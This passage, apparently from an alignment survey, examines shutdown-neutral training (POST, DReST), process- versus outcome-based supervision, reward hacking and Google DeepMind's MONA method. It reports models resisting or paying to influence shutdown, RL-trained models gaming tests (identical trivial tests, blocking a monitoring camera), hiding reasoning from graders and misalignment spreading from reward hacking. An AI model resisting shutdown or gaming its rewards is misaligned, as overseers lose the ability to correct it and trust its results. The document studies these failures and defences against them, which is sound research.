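An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it could run. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if shutdown is early, and 3 instead of 2 if shutdown is late, so it allows shutdown even though its goal is wrong.

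The argument requires that allowing shutdown be better than resisting for at least one possible length and no worse for any other. If resisting helped the agent make more paperclips within a given length, neutrality would not rule it out. POST also does not stop an agent from creating other agents that might resist on its behalf. In the online discussion of the experiments, a defender of the proposal accepted that POST alone gives no guarantee against this. But the defender expected exact copies to be neutral too, and thought a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing.

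### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward scheme called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". An agent goes through the same small environment many times, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. For collecting a coin, the reward is

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

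Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose. The current run is the i-th in the series, n is the number of earlier runs of the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in all of its first ten runs. In the eleventh run, choosing long again multiplies its reward by 0.9⁵, about 0.59, while choosing short multiplies it by 0.9⁻⁵, about 1.69. The agent cannot tell which run it is in, so it cannot alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can within that length.

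They measured these two behaviours separately. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choices, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same length scores 0. The usefulness score is the average share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose.

The agents moved around a grid containing coins and a button that extended the run from four steps to eight. After training, DReST agents averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while agents trained with an ordinary reward averaged 0.20 and 0.94. These agents were very simple, and the researchers tested them in the same grid they had trained in.

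Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks and tested them in unfamiliar grids. Networks trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 for neutrality. DReST networks scored about 0.75 with one training algorithm and 0.77 with another, and were 11% and 17% more useful, respectively, than the ordinary networks. The researchers suspect that random choices kept the DReST networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

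In the same project, researchers trained language models to choose when shutdown would happen and how well to do a task. The original *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported a neutrality score of 1.00 for two models. In October 2026, the researchers found that the order of the answer options had produced part of their language-model results. They repeated the work with larger models, randomized the order of the options and gave the models time to reason. The revised *Towards shutdownable agents* reports neutrality scores between 0.65 and 0.88 for four DReST models, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 after ordinary training. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or higher.

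A more important test let models influence when they were shut down, at the expense of their work. In one example, a model summarizing a legal case could write a script that cut the chance of early shutdown from 65% to 25%. The summary would be worse, so the model's score would fall from 3 to 1 if shutdown was early and from 9 to 7 if it was late. Its expected score would still rise from 5.1 to 5.5, because late shutdown became more likely. A neutral model should decline. The table shows how often models made this trade-off, both in this test and in one where the expected gain was small.

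| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST moved every model in the intended direction, although none had trained on choices of this kind. Random noise alone probably does not explain the change, because it would push the rates towards 50%, and two models fell below 50% in the small-gain test. When influencing shutdown improved the work and had no downside, DReST models still influenced it at least 95% of the time.

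The models were still far from neutral. All four paid to influence shutdown in about two thirds or more of their answers on the main test. They were also small models answering questions about imaginary situations, and none had a real opportunity to resist shutdown.

### Would an agent keep incomplete preferences?

Even if training produces a preferential gap, a capable agent might remove it to avoid being exploited. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines this kind of exploitation, known as a money pump. The fruit trades exploited cyclic preferences, but a money pump can also exploit incomplete ones.

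Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg and has no preference between the egg and a lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to or taken from either option. The agent may trade the egg for the album, and may then give back the album and pay a dollar to recover the egg. It would end up with the egg and a dollar less than it started with. The agent could avoid this loss by ranking the egg and the album against each other, but a POST agent that ranked all its options in this way would no longer satisfy POST.

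In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley answers that the agent's preferences allow both trades but do not require them. The agent can follow the rule of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has traded the egg for the album, it refuses to pay a dollar to trade back. Thornley shows that this rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that they are transitive and the agent can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

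He also argues that AI safety researchers have misread the theorems they cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions, one of which is completeness. It does not state that agents who violate these conditions will lose anything. The complete class theorem concerns policies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions also assume completeness.

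Some critics responded that these results still count as "coherence theorems", which is mostly a disagreement about words. A more substantial objection is that an agent following Thornley's rule may look from the outside as if it had complete preferences, since its earlier choices restrict its later ones. Gustafsson also argues that it is irrational to let past events change one's preference between the same options. Thornley thinks this doesn't matter for engineering, because developers only need an agent that can make a plan and stick to it. He adds that a deployed agent always chooses between options that leave every length possible, and its preferences over those options are complete.

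Thornley's argument is stronger. Incomplete preferences do not force an agent to lose money, so money pumps give it little reason to abandon them. Outside pressure may be a greater threat to those preferences. In the language-model experiments, ordinary training made all four models less neutral, and Qwen3-14B's neutrality score fell from 0.23 to 0.03. A developer who used DReST and then trained the model further with ordinary rewards might undo some of the benefit.

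### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that longer runs are often worth preferring, because an agent can use the extra time to do good work. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100. An ordinary agent collects 100 by choosing the long run, while an agent that chooses between them with equal probability averages 50.5. Both can have perfect usefulness scores, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to test how well neutral agents perform overall.

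Thorstad also doubts that the safeguard is needed. He reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that continuing would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that such results provide little evidence about whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions threatened a catastrophe. He adds that an agent that cared about people would treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that it was about to do harm.

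These are good reasons not to draw strong conclusions from the shutdown experiments, but weaker reasons to reject a safeguard against wrong goals. An agent with such goals may understand the request and still not care about the harm. How much performance is worth giving up depends on how likely such agents are, which current evidence does not settle.

### Which kinds of incoherence could help?

General unreliability is a poor safety measure. It may disrupt long harmful plans, but it also causes accidents, and developers have strong reasons to remove it. Removing an agent's preferences about shutdown is more plausible, because it weakens a specific motive for resisting people while leaving most useful abilities intact. However, it would not prevent an agent from doing harm before anyone decided to stop it, and it would offer little protection if the agent lost nothing by resisting.

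Other targeted changes could reduce how much an agent cares about distant outcomes, or its willingness to use any means that produce a good result. Both depend on what developers reward during training.

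## What changes when training rewards the process instead of the outcome?

In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing. The task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. He uses 3 × 2 = 6 a day, so the answer is 12. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an attempt by a model whose training had rewarded only correct final answers. The model calculated the 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12.

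The table compares that muddled attempt with a sound one and with two invented ones.

| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Outcome reward | Process rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | 6 × 2 = 12 in two days | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Muddled | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | "2 days in a day", so 12 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Slip | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | 6 × 2 = 14 in two days | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Copied | Opens a file of answers | Writes 12 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

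Outcome-based training strengthens the sound, muddled and copied attempts equally. Process-based training gives full reward only to the sound one.

Many bad methods can succeed in a long job, unlike in arithmetic, where few reach the right answer. A sales agent could meet its target through good service, false promises or altered sales records. Rewarding the agent for meeting the target favours whichever method works most reliably. It also favours keeping to one aim over many steps, since that makes success more likely, so outcome-based training could select for coherent agency.

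Uesato and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an assistant works with the same people for a long time. If training rewards their total satisfaction, the assistant may nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, an action earns no extra reward for making their preferences easier to satisfy later. The assistant might still change people's preferences, but training would not encourage it to.

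This protection requires a short optimization horizon. If training added up the approvals from a whole project, an early step that made the overseer more lenient would earn credit for every later approval. Uesato and colleagues avoided this when they used step scores in RL by treating each step as a separate episode. MONA, a later method, makes the same restriction its central rule.

### Ought's case for supervising the process

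Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for process-based systems in *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), an essay for Ought, which was building the AI research assistant Elicit. They said the essay contained almost no new ideas and credited any it did contain mostly to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato.

Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to be able to trust AI systems the way engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope. Nobody could try the telescope out in space beforehand, but engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan well. For AI systems, Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to divide a long task into short pieces that people can understand and check. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, for example, a system could search for studies, check whether each was a randomized trial on similar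 people, discard the weak ones and combine the rest. People could supervise each piece without ever learning whether the supplements worked.

Stuhlmüller and Byun saw two advantages in supervising the process. First, it can be used for important tasks that have no outcome to train on, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over 30 years. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will improve fastest where feedback is quick, as in keeping people watching videos, and may lag in the planning and research that people need to manage it. Second, they called it "safety by construction", because it doesn't use an outcome measure that a system could game. Any such measure is a substitute for what people want, and a sufficiently capable system may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the work.

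The first argument holds when people can recognize good work before seeing its results. The second is too strong, because the overseer's approval is also a measure that a system can learn to game by taking steps that only look good. But a system that games approval of single steps still has less reason to take over the outside world than one rewarded for changing it.

### Two experiments with mathematics

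Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained several versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K. The most outcome-based version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. The most process-based version learned to imitate full solutions written by people. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions to every problem and chose among them either by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. The outcome reward model learned to predict whether the final answer would be right. The step reward model also learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

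| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

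The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but process-based training produced fewer right answers with faulty reasoning. The estimates of faulty reasoning are noisy. One of them is 19.8%, but it would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough.

The outcome reward model's scores unexpectedly agreed more often with human judgements of the steps (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the model to learn than working out the answer. Rewarding a model with these scores, instead of for correct answers, cut its faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. The researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour such as manipulation can improve the measured result, so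 the gap between process-based and outcome-based training may be larger.

The following year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. The OpenAI researchers collected about 800,000 human labels for the steps in 75,000 solutions. Their step reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. One doubtful step therefore gives the whole solution a low score. For instance, four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.3 give about 0.24.

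A version of GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the step reward model chose one. Its choices were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems from the MATH benchmark. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models had trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment using identical solutions, labelled by their large reward model instead of humans, and step labels still worked better than outcome labels.

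OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called this a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer loses by using a safer method, so a negative one means the safer method also works better. OpenAI said it was unknown whether the result would hold outside mathematics. Lightman and colleagues also never used the step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. They showed that step labels produce a better judge, but not what happens when a model is trained to get high scores from that judge.

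Both experiments measured whether the models' reasoning was correct, not whether the models were goal-directed. Correct reasoning can serve any goal, including escaping human control. To show that process-based training weakens coherent agency, researchers would need to compare matched models, as they would for RL. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that their mathematics problems could not be used to study certain safety issues.

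### Why outcome-based training spread

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that rewarding final answers could teach a language model to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model, R1-Zero, which was pre-trained and then trained through RL alone. For most problems a program could check the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution or by running code against tests. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning in a marked section, but nothing rewarded or penalized the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left out the usual stage of imitating human solutions because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

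The model answered each question 16 times, and training compared the answers using the formula

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and consider only the reward for correctness. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes everything in a right answer more likely, including any faulty steps.

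On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. These habits help the model pursue an answer through many steps. They show that rewarding results can produce persistence without any examples of it, but they are not evidence of goals that last beyond the problem.

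DeepSeek had also tried step reward models, and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- A model in training learns to exploit a learned judge, and retraining the judge takes more computing power and complicates the process.

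DeepSeek added that its failure did not prove that the approach could not work. It also said that step reward models were still good at choosing among finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

*Stop Summation* (2025) gives examples of the third problem. When models were trained on the sum of their step scores, one learned to write plausible thinking steps without solving the problem. Others learned to put everything into one enormous step, or to write meaningless text that the judge scored highly. The remedy was to add a reward for correct final answers. Step reward models may also be less useful for choosing among stronger models' answers. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that they gave little or no benefit to DeepSeek-R1 and another model trained with RL, and sometimes did worse than majority voting.

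However, outcome rewards can also be hacked when a learned model assigns them. For questions with no checkable answer, DeepSeek used reward models that predict which response people would prefer. It used them only in the last 400 of the final RL stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Outcome rewards have an advantage in mathematics and coding largely because a program can check the result.

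A 2025 theorem further weakened the case for collecting step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie) proved that learning from final results needs more data than learning from step labels by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, provided that the data cover the relevant situations and actions well enough. Many researchers had assumed that it needs far more data, since the model has to work out which step caused a failure. A polynomial factor can still be large. For a task with 20 steps, a quadratic factor would be 20² = 400, while an exponential factor such as 2²⁰ would be over a million.

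In practice, step labels can still save a lot of data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that, for a chain of n steps, outcome supervision would need about n / ln n times as many examples as process supervision, or about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. This is compatible with the theorem. But a program can check a final answer at almost no cost, while a person has to spend time labeling each step, so outcome supervision can need many more examples and still be cheaper. The theorem is about how much data learning requires, so it gives no reason to think that the two methods produce equally safe systems.

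The evidence about leading developers in 2026 is indirect, because they don't publish full training recipes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still explains DeepSeek's choice in much the same way, but adds that rewarding final results may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. According to *VeriGate* (2026), step reward models can make learning more efficient, but the model being trained learns to exploit them when they are the main reward. Developers probably reward results wherever a program can check them, use learned judges elsewhere, and treat step scores as a supplement at most.

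### How hard is it to switch back?

Stuhlmüller and Byun predicted that both process-based and outcome-based systems would be hard to abandon once established, but outcome-based systems much more so. When a system has separate, understandable parts, its developer can nearly always improve a chosen measure by tuning them all together, but the parts then lose their clear roles and people can no longer check them one at a time. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing.

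The Ought essay also describes how a process-based system might preserve itself. One part would propose changes, and another would reject any that made the system harder to understand, even if they improved results. By the essay's own account, this would protect only individual systems, and it assumes a fairly clear line between parts that have a role and parts that don't. A commenter asked why anyone under strong pressure for results would install such a safeguard. The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to survive by being cheap, since many products can share a standard part. For example, a maker of robot arms could buy a general vision system instead of training its own. Another commenter replied that system maintainers also have a selfish reason to care about process, because a system tuned only for results may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

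The spread of outcome-based RL supports half of the prediction. Developers moved towards rewarding outcomes once that produced better models, and no comparable pressure has moved them back, but this doesn't show that they are stuck. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so for the finished R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. A developer can change its rewards for the next model, so the main obstacle is the performance it would lose relative to its rivals, not the technology.

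### When reward hacking spreads

A model rewarded for outcomes can learn to cheat, for instance on a coding test. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when a model learned to hack its rewards in this way during training, it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to those tasks. They tested remedies less drastic than giving up outcome rewards, such as preventing the hacks, broadening the model's safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable there.

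The last of these is known as inoculation prompting. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to see itself as breaking the rules. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other experiments. Misalignment rose clearly when models began to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. With inoculation prompts, models that hacked showed about as little wider misalignment as models that never hacked.

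In a variation on the remedy, the researchers trained a model on invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model professed this belief even in debate and under adversarial questioning, but misalignment still spread. A model can apparently learn to state a belief without that belief changing the effects of later training.

These results weaken the commercial case for process-based training, because a developer can avoid some of the harm by changing a prompt. But inoculation prompting doesn't remove the incentive to hack, and it doesn't reduce the pressure to pursue a result over many steps.

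### When step scores depend on results

Some training that developers call process supervision still rewards outcomes. Having people label each step is expensive, so developers often score a step by letting the model continue from it several times and taking the fraction of continuations that succeed. Suppose the sales agent promises a discount that the company will not honour. If 8 of 10 continuations meet the sales target, the step scores 0.8, though an overseer who knew the company's policy would give it 0.

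*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) scores each step by adding a judgement of the step itself to a reward for the correctness of the final solution, discounted for the number of steps in between. Every step on the way to a correct solution therefore gains some reward, even if the step was unsound. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes PRIME, a method that trains its step reward model on final results alone.

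Jia and colleagues gave such methods a theoretical basis by proving that the advantage function can provide an ideal step score. This function measures how much better a step is than what the model would usually do at that point. If the agent normally meets its target half the time and the false promise raises this to 80%, the promise has an advantage of 0.3. Scoring steps this way is good for finding the ones that lead to success, but it brings back the pressure that process-based training was meant to remove.

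The problem is worst for agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that outside mathematics it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so researchers estimate this from the eventual outcome. Human judgements of steps can also depend on outcomes. The people who labelled steps for Lightman and colleagues could see the correct final answer, and an overseer who is unsure about a step may judge it by whether similar steps worked before. The source of the step score is what matters for safety, whatever the method is called.

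A program can sometimes check a step without looking at the result. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, to train models that find errors in proofs written in ordinary language. The reward depends separately on how many sound steps and how many faulty steps the model labels correctly, so a model that approves every step won't earn a high reward. This is promising for mathematics, but no comparable program can check whether an email to a customer is honest.

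Judging a model's written reasoning puts pressure on the model to make that reasoning acceptable, and it may respond by writing less informative reasoning instead of changing its behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI described keeping this reasoning from automated graders. A developer can do the same and still use process-based training by rewarding the actions a model proposes without grading its private reasoning.

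### Can approved steps add up to good work?

In a strict version of process-based training, a model thinks in a sealed environment and then proposes one action. An overseer judges the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training never uses the outcome. This removes one route to power-seeking. If a model happened to gain unauthorized access and did better work as a result, it would get no reward for that, so training would not teach it to seek more access. It might still learn to write misleading proposals, but that is less dangerous than learning to escape.

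A model trained this way could still acquire long-term goals. An overseer approves a step partly because of its expected consequences, so a model that thinks about the future will predict approval better. It may develop preferences about some of those future events, and training will strengthen them as long as they also help it win approval. A conflict between these preferences and approval would appear only when a capable model saw a chance to satisfy them without approval, and a low score would then come too late to stop it. If this is right, process-based training reduces the reward for long-term scheming but may not prevent long-term goals from forming.

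Under the strict version, checking the AI's steps could also take a lot of work, in the worst case nearly as much as doing the project. For example, an AI designing an aircraft might propose emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper the steel. This might be an excellent question, but the overseer cannot tell without understanding much of the design. The model is trained only to get approval, so the overseer has to prefer this question to thousands of others that sound just as reasonable but would not advance the project.

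Rewarding the process hurts performance most when the best action is one that people don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played its famous move 37, which human experts would not have recommended. An overseer who judged moves by human standards would have given it a low score, while a reward for winning could reinforce it.

A model trained on people's approval could learn to do better work than they can, because people can often recognize good work that they could not have produced. An editor may choose the best of a hundred plots without being able to invent any of them, and a model that learns which plots the editor prefers could become a better writer than the editor. When Uesato and colleagues used step scores in RL, the model wrote 96 candidates for each step and learned from the one with the highest score. That candidate could be better than anything the judge would have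 written. Some critics conclude that pure process feedback can only teach a model to imitate its teacher, but this follows only if the model is trained on human-written solutions.

The reply answers the claim about imitation, but not the example of move 37. Training on approval can make a model better than its overseer at producing good steps, but it can't teach the model to take good steps that the overseer thinks are bad. Better tools, such as AI assistants that explain a proposal's likely effects, would help the overseer recognize more good steps, though each check would take longer. The disadvantage of process-based training should therefore be smallest where good steps are easy to recognize but hard to invent, and largest in long technical projects where only the result shows which steps were good.

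## Can a system trained to be short-sighted still do long tasks well?

Many useful steps in a long project bring no immediate reward. A builder who has dug the foundations has no house to sell yet, so an agent that learned only from immediate reward would not learn to dig. Ordinary RL fixes this by passing credit back from the finished house to the foundations. But it also passes credit back to an early step that sets up a later trick, such as getting a friend appointed as the building inspector.

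In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to reward the foundations without rewarding the trick. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training adjusts each action using only the reward for that step. An overseer who looks further ahead adds to this reward when the step seems likely to help later.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward. For example, the agent gains nothing by appointing the friend until the friend approves a faulty house. A chatbot that flatters a user commits a single-step hack, because the flattering answer earns a high rating at once. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say they think developers can, in some cases, prevent bad behaviour that they expect but will not be able to recognize, if the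 agent learns only long-term plans that people can understand.

### From ordinary RL to MONA

At step i of a task, ordinary RL favours the action with the highest expected value of rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …, up to the end of the task. Myopic training keeps only rᵢ, and MONA adds the overseer's approval, Aᵢ:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A developer can cut each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and run a standard RL algorithm on them.

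A MONA overseer has to judge each action without using its results, as in the strict version of process-based training. If an agent emails a supplier, ordinary RL can reward the agent when a useful reply arrives, but MONA can't.

To show what this changes, Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from each event to the events it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by setting that thing directly. In the diagram, this is true when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action's score. Under ordinary RL, such paths run through the whole task:

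action → resulting state → next state → … → later state → later reward

Without MONA, every later reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but those states don't affect any reward that counts. The theorem shows that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the state its action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval the action receives, but no later state or reward.

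A MONA agent can therefore still gain by making a bad step look good, but not by making the overseer easier to fool later. The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates, so a model could still have motives it acquired in another way.

### Two boxes and a camera

The simplest test of MONA is Camera Dropbox, a game on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, and the game then continues after the first box goes in.

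The agent earns 1 for each box that goes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, up to a limit of 50 steps. If it takes six steps to push in one box, it earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. If it blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes, it earns at least 2 − 0.50 = 1.50, even if it uses all 50 steps. Pushing in one box without blocking the camera can never earn more than 0.99, so an agent that maximizes reward over the whole game should block the camera whenever it has time to push in both boxes.

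A one-step agent compares only its next moves. Suppose it is six steps from scoring with one box. One move brings it a step closer, while another starts to put a box in front of the camera and leaves it seven steps away. (These step counts are invented.) Each move reduces the reward by 0.01 and scores nothing yet, so without approval the agent has no reason to prefer either. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval for each move from the reward that an agent following the intended plan could still expect afterward.

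| Next move | Immediate reward | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards scoring with one box | −0.01 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Towards blocking the camera | −0.01 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The agent moves towards the hole. The second box would still eventually earn it a reward of 1, but too late to affect this choice.

The researchers also tried horizons between one step and the whole game. With good approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

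The safe range depended on how hard the hack was. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could have a longer horizon without learning to block it. A developer could use this to give an agent more foresight, but would need to know roughly how many steps the shortest dangerous plan would take, which nobody knows for a real agent with internet access.

A longer horizon does not always produce better results. Farquhar and colleagues describe a three-step task in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, because the two-step agent chooses a path that looks better over two steps but turns out much worse by the third. For similar reasons, an agent may stumble into a hack longer than its horizon if the first steps happen to earn reward on their own. The researchers consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, which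 seems right, but a short horizon still does not guarantee that an agent will avoid long hacks.

### An agent that writes its own tests

The gridworld shows how the method works, but a language model can find many more ways to cheat. In another experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, solved short programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests for each problem and then writing code to pass them. This resembles a job in which people can't fully check the result and rely on the agent to help define success.

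Another language model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but had no instructions to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code earned a reward equal to the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character. Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

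After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL was cheating. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order. Its code then returned any list unchanged. This code passed all ten tests and avoided a penalty of 0.016 because it was eight characters shorter than code that sorted the list. On the same problem, the MONA model wrote code that sorted the list.

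Across ten training runs of each kind, ordinary RL earned the higher measured reward, but MONA scored higher on hidden tests of good quality. Farquhar and colleagues plot these scores as curves but do not state the final values. In a separate experiment on loan applications, ordinary RL came to rely on an attribute the designers had forbidden, while MONA did not.

Both methods received the same step scores, but ordinary RL still learned to cheat because it also credited the tests with the reward that the code earned later. This supports pairing step scores with a short horizon. Many developers who reward steps no longer use a short horizon.

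In a podcast interview, Daniel Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why MONA did not also lead to trivial tests in the experiment. Ten copies of a correct test should satisfy a grader that checks only correctness, and they are easy to write. Lindner answered that the grader probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions did not mention thoroughness. The researchers had never tried a grader that didn't do this. He also thought that the model was unlikely to start out writing trivial tests, and that MONA would give it no incentive to start.

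Ordinary RL learned to cheat with the same grader, so the grader's preference can't explain the difference between the methods. But Filan's question still matters because MONA works best when the first step of a hack looks at least slightly worse to the overseer than honest work. If both look equally good, the result depends on what the model tends to try first. Lindner expects the set-up for a hack to look odd to people even when they can't say what is wrong with it. That is plausible for ten identical tests, but less certain for a system that is good at making its proposals look normal.

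The researchers also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored such arrangements but eventually bid up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. The researchers blame this mainly on problems with the training set-up. Since ordinary RL didn't produce the expected hacking, the only evidence that MONA prevents hacking by language models comes from the two-step programming and loan tasks.

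### Can the agent become better than its overseer?

An agent that only imitates an expert can at best match the expert. MONA can do better, and Farquhar and colleagues prove this for one kind of approval. Let approval equal the reward that the expert would expect to earn by taking over after the agent's action. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + expected reward if the expert finishes the task

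The expert's usual action is one of the options, so the best option scores at least as high. The same holds at every later step. Therefore, with perfect training, the agent's total expected reward is at least as high as the expert's.

For example, an expert might usually begin a market report by summarizing old data, and the finished report might score 60 out of 100. If asked to compare first steps, the expert might realize that interviewing customers first would lead to a report that scores 75. The agent learns to start with interviews. When it chooses its next step in the same way, it may improve on the expert again and score above 75.

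MONA still excludes steps whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have found AlphaGo's move 37, for example, difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, is less sure. He points out that the human champion, Lee Sedol, thought hard about the move, and that commentators found it unusual but did not dismiss it. Some of the strange opening moves that Go programs have discovered make sense to people only after they look about ten moves ahead, which is still a small part of a game of around 200 moves.

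Filan suggested measuring how much performance MONA gives up by using it to train a Go program, with approval from a program about as strong as a good amateur, and seeing how far the trained program surpassed its overseer. Go would suit this test because the true score is always clear. Lindner liked the idea and expected such a program to become significantly superhuman with a good approval signal, though not to find every exceptional move. He hopes MONA can produce agents good enough for valuable work, such as AI safety research, with much less risk, but he does not claim that it can match ordinary RL when the reward is well specified.

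### Why approval must not depend on results

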